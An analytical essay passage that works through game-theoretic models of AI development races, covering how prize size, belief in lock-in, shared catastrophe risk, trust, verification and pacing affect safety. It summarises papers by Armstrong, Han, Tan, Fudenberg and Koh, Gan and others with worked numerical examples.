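A simplified version shows why. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, which is worth −e. If it uses its technology now, the attempt ends the race with probability q, and this includes a probability d of disaster. If the attempt doesn't end the race, the laggard loses. Gambling is worth −d − (1 − q)e, which is better than −e if

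qe > d

If the laggard's technology has a 50% chance of ending the race and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, the laggard gambles once enmity (e) is above 0.22. If the technology is half as effective and just as dangerous, e has to be above 0.44. In the full model the laggard might also catch up by waiting, which changes the threshold, but its decision still depends on enmity multiplied by how well its technology works. A laggard whose technology is very unlikely to work therefore won't gamble, even if its enmity is high.

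The models therefore give different results for tied races. In Armstrong's model, with public information, the race is most dangerous when the teams are tied. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a tie can be safer than a race between a leader and a capable laggard if enmity is high. A tied state can wait because it still has a good chance of winning safely later, while a laggard hurries because its chances are running out. The leader may then hurry as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. People who fear lock-in by a rival often want their own side to build a lead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a lead makes the race safer if it is so large that the rival gives up, but a moderate lead over a frightened rival could be more dangerous than no lead.

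Safety research can also backfire, because making a very dangerous technology slightly safer can persuade states to use it. In an example with e = 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they can build, whatever their position, as long as its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. If the risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it, and the race is much less likely to end in disaster. When e is 0.6, the technology has to be more dangerous before they hold back, and the overall risk reaches a higher peak. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals might not manage.

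### One final prize or rewards along the way

In the models so far, the winner receives a single prize at the end. AI companies also earn money from each model they sell, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes both kinds of reward. Developers need W rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. They share a benefit b in each round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize B. Careful developers pay a cost in each round. Careless ones save that cost and work v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium, and the paper examines which behaviour spreads.

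The effect of the final prize on safety depends on how its value per round compares with the benefit of a single round. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit of each round is 4. If supremacy takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round and outweighs everything else. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and developers care about current business. With a 60% risk of disaster, careless developers take over in the 100-round race, while careful ones take over in the million-round race.

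A belief in lock-in raises B, the prize for winning, so a distant goal can matter as much as a near one. Under the paper's payoffs, with a 60% risk of disaster and a 10% chance of being caught, careless developers do better than careful ones once the prize exceeds about 0.46 per round. That threshold is less than an eighth of the ordinary benefit of 4, so the prize can change behaviour well before it becomes the main source of income.

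After that, a larger prize makes surprisingly little difference. When B dominates, carelessness spreads unless

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

and B does not appear in this condition. The prize multiplies the payoffs of careful and careless developers alike, so it cancels out. If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, carefulness prevails when the risk of disaster is above 78%, whether the prize is large or astronomical.

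Developers as a group do better by being careful when the risk is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% in this example. Between 33% and 78% they are in a dilemma, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm, because everyone in the race gains by hurrying. But this calculation counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also hurts people outside the race, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

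The dilemma may also be milder than this suggests, because the model lets every developer compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development became less common on these networks for almost all the parameter values tested, but stayed about as common on networks where every developer had the same number of connections.

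In Han's model, intermediate rewards make developers more careful. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) is less reassuring about them. It models the race as an *all-pay contest*, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. If the winner takes everything, only the most competitive teams take part, so there are unlikely ever to be very many. An intermediate prize, for a result short of a dominant AGI, improves the quality of research, but it also raises the chance that someone finds the dominant AGI, which makes public control more urgent.

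Developers in Han's model are already in the race and choose how careful to be, while those in Naudé and Dimitri's all-pay contest choose whether to enter and how much to spend on research. A developer who believes in lock-in may think an intermediate prize is worthless, since whoever wins the final prize could take it away. Discounting the intermediate prize makes developers more careless in Han's model and discourages research in the all-pay contest, although in the contest belief in lock-in also makes the final prize more attractive. The net effect on danger is unclear, but Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI to lower the payoffs and using government purchasing to encourage cooperation.

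### How many firms are in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, they expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make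 AI safer because firms spend some of the money on safety.

A belief in lock-in would raise the value of being first, which should shift resources from safety to speed. It could also change the number of competitors. A permanent prize might attract companies and governments that would otherwise have bought AI from someone else, and in this model more competitors make the race less safe. Or it might deter those with little chance of winning, as in Naudé and Dimitri's contest.

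*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. Each laboratory keeps a stake in its business if there is no catastrophe, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Gan quantifies the size of this prize as the prize share, which is its fraction of everything the industry stands to gain.

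| Change to the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Prize share of 25% | 49% |
| Prize share of 50% (the starting case) | 75% |
| Prize share of 75% | 81% |
| Half as much advantage from arriving early | 49% |
| Twice as much advantage from arriving early | 81% |
| Two laboratories instead of three | 53% |
| Four laboratories | 81% |

If laboratories believe in lock-in, the prize share moves towards 100%, because a laboratory that loses for good keeps nothing. The last increase in the prize share adds only six points because the laboratories are already devoting 95% of their computing power to research, the most the model allows. If the prize and the laboratories' other stakes grow together, the prize share and the risk stay the same. Gan assumed the 75% in the starting case and chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at a speed that was also assumed. The table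 is therefore better evidence about which way the risk moves than about how high it is.

### When a bigger prize does not reduce safety

These models mostly support the claim that a bigger prize reduces safety, if "bigger" means a bigger difference between winning and losing. Raising enmity doesn't make a race safer in any of the models that include it. But a larger prize does little or no harm under several conditions.

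One is that the winner has more to lose from its own disaster when the prize is larger. This is easier to see if Armstrong's equation for uninformed teams uses the original values instead of e:

s = μ(V_win − V_disaster) / (n(V_win − V_lose))

V_win appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A larger prize makes coming first more tempting, but it also means a team loses more if it comes first with an AI that fails. Take two teams with μ = 1, V_lose = 80 and V_disaster = 0. If V_win is 100, they take every precaution. If it is 1,000, the risk of disaster is 46%, and if it is a million, the risk is 50%. Almost all of the added risk comes from the first tenfold increase in the prize, and the next thousandfold increase adds only four percentage points.

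The winner may also suffer more from a disaster it causes than from one that a rival causes. Its directors might go to prison, or the accident might destroy its own buildings first. Suppose that this costs an extra d, on the scale where the difference between a safe win and an ordinary disaster is 1. Repeating Armstrong's derivation with this extra term gives

s = (d + μ(1 + d)/n) / (e + d)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk falls from 50% when d is 0 to 17% when d is 0.5, and to zero when d is 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a related result, that expected safety never falls as disaster becomes more harmful on average. They suggest that democracies may care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies, but a democracy racing against a careless autocracy would still take fewer precautions than against another democracy.

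Liability and blame can only make this difference if someone survives to impose them. If the disaster is human extinction, a team is no worse off for having caused it, so d is zero. The mechanism therefore works best for accidents that most people survive, and worst for the loss of control that people who expect lock-in often fear. In some models of when to deploy a dangerous AI, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision.

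Stakes also matter little if carelessness doesn't help a team win. With two uninformed teams and μ = 2, Armstrong's equation gives complete safety even at e = 1, because cutting corners gains too little to justify the risk. The same holds if the race is decided by luck, as in the low-decisiveness cases. Someone who believes in lock-in will skimp on safety only if they also think doing so will help them win.

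The models build in an assumption about technology, that safety work slows a team down. In Armstrong's score, c − s, every precaution does. But some safety work probably speeds a team up, since customers and armies would pay more for an AI that reliably does what they ask. A larger prize would then be a reason to do more of that work, but not the rest, such as months of testing for dangers that may never appear.

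Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Lock-in would remove this reason to wait, because a firm couldn't benefit from learning from a rival's success if the rival had already won permanently.

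## Does fear of a shared catastrophe stop the race?

An AI that escaped control would harm both the state that built it and its rivals, so both sides have a reason for restraint that most arms races lack. Three recent models of rival states differ on how much this matters. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the race. Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable, but only if each country trusts the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a state may pause even while its rival races.

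### When the ruin cancels out

Tan released a formal model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. Its AI works with probability π and brings a prize V, of which a share S goes to the other state, the follower. With probability 1 − π the AI fails, and both states suffer a ruin that costs each of them D. On average,

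leading is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

following is worth SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan expects S to be close to zero for AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. To take made-up numbers, suppose that S is zero, the AI has an even chance of working, deployment costs 10, ruin costs 100 and the prize is 60:

- Leading is worth 30 − 50 − 10, or −30.
- Following is worth 0 − 50, or −50.

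Leading and following are both bad, but leading is better by 20. Both include the same expected loss of 50 from ruin, so that loss doesn't affect a state's choice between them. If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, leading is worth −480 and following −500, and the difference is still 20.

When S is zero, leading beats following if the prize is above I/π, which is 20 here, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 120. Between 20 and 120, a state deploys an AI that it expects to leave it worse off, because it expects to do even worse if its rival goes first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Raising the cost of ruin to 1,000 moves the upper limit from 120 to 1,020 and leaves the lower limit at 20. States still race for the same prizes as before, but they now expect to lose by racing for many more of them.

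Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not launch a first strike survives. Waiting therefore has a payoff of about zero, and a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a similar argument from the writer Hunter Ash that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building an AGI and "firing" it are the same action.

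The two cases differ in what a state gets by waiting. In Tan's AGI race, a state that waits gets −50 because its rival deploys instead. If the rival would also wait, nobody deploys and the state gets 0, which is better than the −30 it gets by leading. The table adds this outcome to Tan's payoffs, with the assumption that if both states rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| Cost of ruin | Neither deploys | The state deploys alone | The rival deploys alone | Both rush | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
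|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −30 | −50 | −40 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0 | −480 | −500 | −490 | 2% |

This is a trust dilemma, and how bad ruin would be now matters a great deal. A state that thinks its rival has even a small chance of holding back has a strong reason to hold back too. The same is true throughout the suicide region. Above it, leading is worth more than zero and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A worse catastrophe turns some of these prisoner's dilemmas into trust dilemmas. With a prize of 200, for example, a state that deploys alone gets 40 if ruin is valued at −100, but −410 if ruin is valued at −1,000.

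Tan's conclusion follows if each state is sure the other is about to deploy. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that when the risk is high, each of two competitors prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

### Would a warning shot help?

Tan doubts that an AI accident short of extinction, a "Chernobyl moment", would frighten governments into cooperating, as some people expect. The accident would raise governments' estimate of D, but D does not affect whether leading is better than following.

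Fear of a shared catastrophe could even speed up the race if each state thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose a state believes that its own AI would work 50% of the time and its rival's only 40%. The ruin terms no longer cancel, because going first lowers the risk by ten percentage points. If ruin is a loss of 100, this reduction is worth 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. A worse catastrophe makes going first more attractive still. Both states can reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about who is safer.

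The doubt about warning shots again depends on each government expecting its rival to deploy. In the table, if an accident raised the estimated loss from ruin from 100 to 1,000, a government would need to be only 2% confident, rather than 25%, that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If both governments saw the accident, each might also become more confident that the other had grown cautious.

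An accident could also change estimates of π. If both states came to think that an AI had a 10% chance of working instead of 50%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 20 to 100. This higher threshold would hardly deter a state that expects to win permanent control of the world.

The real Chernobyl accident is a limited guide. Within months of the accident in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. Neither treaty required a state to give up reactors or weapons, whereas an agreement to stop racing would require both sides to give up a chance of winning.

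### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan thinks a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to do so. Both are meant to make a state deploy only when the two states together would gain. Since both states would suffer the ruin, it counts twice in their combined payoff, and the prize in the example would have to be above 220 to justify deploying.

**Liability** would make the leader pay a penalty that the follower does not, so the penalty wouldn't cancel out. Raising the threshold to 220 would require a penalty of twice one state's loss from ruin, or 200 here. Nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction, so the developer would have to put up the money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

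Tan acknowledges that no company or state could put up a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still help. In the example, a penalty of 50 raises the threshold from 20 to 70. But a state might forfeit its deposit in return for dominance, and somebody has to hold the money. A government can require deposits from companies in its own country, but no authority could require them from the United States and China.

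**Prize-sharing** would guarantee the follower part of the winnings, for example through a windfall clause. The threshold is then I/((1 − 2S)π), where S is the follower's share, and it rises slowly at first. A quarter share raises it only from 20 to 40. Raising it to 220 requires a share of about 45%, or 49.5% if the loss from ruin is 1,000. An equal split removes any reason to be first.

Someone who believes in lock-in would expect the promise to be hard to enforce. Once the winner controls the courts and armies the loser could appeal to, the loser gets its share only if the winner still wants to give it. Giving both sides some control over the AI before it is finished would be more credible than a promise to share later.

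Tan also recommends verification, which could calm a race while both states know that neither is close to finishing. Near the end, verification could instead provoke the state that is behind to gamble, so Tan wants it to come with prize-sharing.

### How much trust restraint needs

In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. Here x is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerated rival, A − B is the first-mover advantage, and c is the loss both countries suffer if either accelerates. Mutual restraint becomes stable if c is larger than that product. The paper's summary compares c with the whole first-mover advantage, but a much smaller loss is enough. If x is 30% and the advantage is 100, c only has to be above 20, because accelerating alone improves a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points,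 so its expected gain is a fifth of the advantage.

Even when mutual restraint is stable, a race is stable too. If the rival accelerates, a country suffers the loss c whatever it does, so c cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. For the country to hold back, it must think the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. The table assumes that coming first is worth 120 and coming second is worth 20.

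| Shared cost (c) | Neither accelerates | The country accelerates alone | The rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70 | 75 | 35 | 55 | No level is enough |
| 30 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | −10 | −50 | −30 | 20% |

Fear of catastrophe can therefore lower the trust needed for restraint, but not to zero. A belief in lock-in raises the trust needed if it widens the first-mover advantage. If the advantage is 1,000 instead of 100, racing is the better choice at any level of trust, even with a shared loss of 100.

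In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI and can revise their choices. They can agree to develop AI carefully and to accelerate permanently if either cheats. Suppose c is 15, too low to prevent a single-round race. In each round without AGI, careful countries earn 4 each, two accelerating countries earn 3 each, and a country that accelerates alone earns 6. Restraint then holds unless the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is above about 73%. If neither country can respond to the other's cheating, restraint fails however likely AGI is to arrive.

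Punishment works only if there is another round in which to impose it. A country that expects the next system to settle everything has little reason to fear later punishment, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. Countries must also be able to detect cheating, and Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, which ends in mutual sabotage. Adding destabilising weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

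### Pausing while the rival races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if that state raced, and no chance if it paused. The paper bases the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

As before, W is the winner's advantage, and the outcomes are worth 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe. Two other variables, the capability gap and uncertainty, determine each state's chance of winning. The paper describes uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas somebody always wins. More uncertainty reduces how much a lead, or a decision to race, improves a state's chance of winning.

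The threshold for a mutual pause is easiest to calculate for equally capable states in a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with uncertainty set at 0.1:

1. If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5.
2. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 81.8%. Its AI is safe 85% of the time, so racing is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C).
3. The two are equal when C is about 1.59.

A mutual pause is therefore stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as far below total defeat as victory is above it. Pausing against a rival that races requires a much higher C:

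| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both states race | A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable | Both states pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |
| W = 1, uncertainty 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |

The paper calls the three ranges *Preemption*, *Trust* and *Safe Harmony*. If losing is worth 30% as much as winning, the threshold for a mutual pause falls by about half. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it slightly more and also makes states far more willing to pause alone. People who believe in lock-in and expect even a small lead to be decisive are in the first row.

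A fourth case, *Subversion*, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, and the frontrunner still wins 62% of the time. When W is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races if C is between about 1.35 and 3.56. So a state that thinks its lead makes a pause safe may find that its rival races anyway.

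The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. It cites open letters by experts, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the founding of AI safety institutes. But governments could sign declarations and found institutes while continuing to race. In the model, states that are worried but still below the threshold do keep racing. The evidence suggests that C has risen, but doesn't show how close it is to the 1.59 or 8.86 needed for a pause.

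### What one state's restraint achieves

States in this model sometimes pause alone because a paused state can still win the race. Although the paper's term is "moratorium", a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but slowly and with complete safety. If both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one of two equally capable states pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the risk to 12.3%.

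Suppose instead that a paused state builds nothing and can't win. If its rival races, the risk is 15% whether or not the state joins in. With W at 1, pausing is worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. The catastrophe term cancels, as in Tan's model, and racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. The models give different results for pausing against a racing rival largely because they make different assumptions about whether pausing lowers the total risk.

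Restraint would also lower the risk if two racing programmes were more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but assume it is false. If the shared cost in their game rose from 30 to 55 when both countries accelerated, a country whose rival accelerated would do better to hold back, getting 20 instead of 15. In the comments under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author agrees that holding back can be the only equilibrium if the loser's AI could also cause doom.

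In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a leader and a follower six months behind. Most of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, so when the leader stops, the follower slows down and needs 12 months to catch up.

| What the two countries do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
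| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |

The leader achieves almost all of the reduction by itself. These numbers are based on an assumed scenario in which AI development without a pause is extremely dangerous and the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. When Gan instead lets both programmes run to completion, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% if the first finisher can end the danger.

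Slowing down at the wrong time can backfire. Gan finds that a domestic limit on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most capable, and lets the follower catch up.

Fear can also weaken an agreement. To deter cheating, a country must be willing to restart its own programme if it catches its rival. At the start of Gan's scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive.

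### Which assumptions come with a belief in lock-in?

Anyone who thinks the first developer will fix the long-run future must also think the winner can overpower its rivals. This supports Gan's assumption that the first to finish could end the danger from both programmes. The belief doesn't imply that S is zero or W is one, because a winner with permanent control could choose to share the benefits. But the loser would depend on the winner's goodwill, so many people who hold the belief will expect something close to winner-take-all.

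A government that expects the first AI developer to lock in the long-run future need not assume that its rival will race whatever happens. Evidence of the rival's intentions could change its judgement. But expecting lock-in can make that judgement more pessimistic, because if each government thinks the other also expects lock-in, each has more reason to expect a race.

Even if the belief is true, restraint might still lower the total risk. That depends on whether a cautious developer could still win, whether the loser's AI is dangerous, and how much safety research a delay allows.

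Someone who believes in lock-in can still think extinction is far worse than defeat. In a plain-language article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan argues that states see guaranteed defeat and loss of sovereignty as the worse outcome. The formal model doesn't depend on this claim, because once the rival is sure to deploy, ruin drops out of the comparison, however terrible it is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the ranking matters a great deal. With equally capable states and uncertainty at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable only if enmity, e, is below about 0.39, and pausing alone makes sense only if it is below about 0.10, so a state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe would race.

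The value of winning also matters if restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the race as a trust dilemma if the chance of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is how much better victory is than the present and D is how much worse doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk above 10% is enough. One commenter objected that victory might be better than doom is bad, because the winner could use all the resources within reach for its own values. If victory is nine times as good as doom is bad, the risk has to be above 90%.

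A larger prize also makes an agreement harder to enforce, though not impossible. In Gan's basic example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If each country values control four times as much as its other reasons to survive, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. As the value of control grows without limit, the required chance rises to about 70%. Inspectors would then have to catch most violations while the other country could still respond, and they may have very little time to do so if AI can improve itself quickly.

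## Would companies race even without a permanent prize?

A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The loss need not be permanent, because the company can win customers back with its next model. Several economists have studied whether this pressure alone could cause a dangerous race. In the economists' models, firms compete for profit, a disaster would ruin all of them, and no firm can fix the long-run future by winning.

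*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that divide their computing power between performance and safety. A firm with twice its only rival's performance wins two times out of three, so small leads aren't decisive. Cheaper computing still makes two identical firms less safe if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. For example, if performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and the odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to safety divided by the square of performance, doubling all the computing power cuts those odds by about 29%. A small subsidy to one firm can also reduce safety, while a very large one lets that firm win and still be careful.

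### When a profit-seeking firm stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms that each improve a technology at a constant speed until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, both face the same *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If both stop before disaster strikes, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

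By advancing a little further, a firm raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them. It carries on as long as

growth rate of profit from advancing > hazard rate

If another year of development raises profit by 30% and the hazard rate is 20% a year, the firm continues. It stops once the hazard rate reaches 30%. Multiplying all profits by a thousand doesn't change the decision, because percentage growth stays the same.

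Competition for market share raises that growth rate. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology increases the revenue a firm can compete for at a rate of 30% a year. It also takes customers from the rival, which adds another 50 percentage points to the growth rate when the two firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year.

| | When development stops | Hazard rate by then | Chance of disaster by then |
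|---|---|---|---|
| Customers split evenly whatever the firms do | 1.0 years | 30% | 22% |
| Firms compete for customers, earliest possible stop | 1.9 years | 43% | 44% |
| Firms compete for customers, latest possible stop | 3.5 years | 80% | 78% |

Ordinary rivalry at least doubles the risk in this example, although neither firm expects to win anything permanent. Both firms eventually stop because, at the latest possible date, each prefers to stop if its rival has stopped, and each can see at once what the other does. Whoever stops first knows the other will follow. If the hazard rate always stays below profit growth, neither firm stops and disaster eventually happens.

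The rule changes if the technology remains dangerous after development ends. A firm then keeps developing until profit growth falls to the yearly increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and each year of development adds five percentage points to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is already 10%, a firm stops when profit growth falls below 25%. If it is already 40%, the firm has "nothing left to lose", as Fudenberg and Koh put it, and continues until growth falls below 10%.

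### Slow detection and low trust

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, and suppose instead that the news arrives after a random delay. In their numerical example, a year of progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and the hazard rate is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If both firms stop together, the outcome is worth ten years of current profit to each. If both race until disaster, it is worth 1.2 years of profit to each. If one stops and its rival never does, it is worth 0.7 years of profit to the firm that stops.

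A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. Racing until disaster can therefore be an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(hazard rate − own gain + harm from the rival) / (discount rate × own gain)

This limit is 15 years in the example, so slow detection is not much of a problem for patient firms facing such an obvious danger. If they discount the future at 50% a year, the limit falls to three years. Firms can still stop together even when detection takes longer than the limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds that growing computing power shortens the time in which anyone can still respond to a breach, so a delay that is tolerable today could be too long later.

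Distrust is more damaging. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, and that news of a stop takes two years on average. With the other numbers unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
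| Above 17% | Two willing firms probably stop; at 50%, the chance that they race until disaster is at most 4% |

A little trust is enough to keep the firms from racing until disaster here because racing is extremely dangerous. If the hazard rate is 60% instead of 100%, both firms race until disaster unless each thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the other is willing to stop.

Trust matters because a firm that stops alone can still be harmed by a disaster its rival causes, as in Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

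Faster monitoring can at first make it harder for firms to stop together. If a firm can quickly learn what its rival did, it can keep going until it confirms that the rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. When firms put the chance that their rival is willing to stop at about 8%, stopping together is possible if the average delay in learning that a rival has stopped is longer than about 28 months. It is impossible with delays between 7 and 28 months. With delays shorter than 7 months, a firm can risk stopping first because its rival will soon know.

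### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume development whenever they like. Safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, but more slowly than firms can advance at full speed. There is no danger up to that level, but beyond it both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. *Pacing*, which several company leaders endorsed in 2026, here means developing no faster than the safe level rises.

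In a simple case, the hazard rate is constant above the safe level. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit at full speed, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a − b. If both pace, their profits grow at g(a − b) without risk. The firms therefore prefer pacing only if the hazard rate is at least (1 − g)(a − b), which is the growth they give up by pacing.

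Between that limit and (1 − g)a, either pacing or racing can be stable, because a company doesn't gain by slowing down against a rival that always races. Above (1 − g)a, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when capabilities are public.

If a is 20% a year, b is 15% and g is one half, the limits are 2.5% and 10%. The last column shows how long firms can keep new capabilities hidden before pacing breaks down, assuming a discount rate of 10%.

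| Hazard rate above the safe level | Stable outcome when capabilities are public | Longest delay before disclosure that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing | None |
| 3% | Pacing or racing | 11 months |
| 5% | Pacing or racing | 4.7 years |
| 8% | Pacing or racing | 14 years |
| Above 10% | Pacing | Any |

In the low-hazard region, both firms are better off racing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. Society could still be worse off, since the firms count only their own lost profits. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth while waiting for it. But if capabilities are already far above the safe level, a leader may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise be stable.

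Cheating is more attractive when firms can hide their models. A firm that secretly develops at full speed for two years, while its rival advances at half speed, is a year ahead before anyone can respond. The rival can retaliate by racing, but the cheat keeps its lead. If disclosure is delayed at all, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, even when the hazard rate is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from giving an outside evaluator, such as METR, access to their internal development, so that a rival learns of progress before a model is released.

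### How much of the race is a contest?

Gan's three-laboratory model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much of a race comes from the desire to finish first. It covers a "takeoff period" from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything. Racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they use 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a risk of about 6%. The research share is 800 times smaller, but the period is only about four times as long because computing power doubles every six months.

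Gan attributes the difference to two forces. First, arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the business of all three laboratories, but each considers only its own loss, which is a third of the total.

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, and Gan calls the resulting reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. At racing speed a month is worth a lot, and its value falls as development slows. Each laboratory slows down until the value of a month has fallen to what it would lose by waiting:

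- Under a common rule, waiting costs only the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. Somebody wins the prize whatever the speed, so the contest gives the group no reason to hurry.
- A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction to justify the wait, or 0.75%.
- The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points, which brings the total to about 8.3%.

Removing each force separately gives the two middle rows below.

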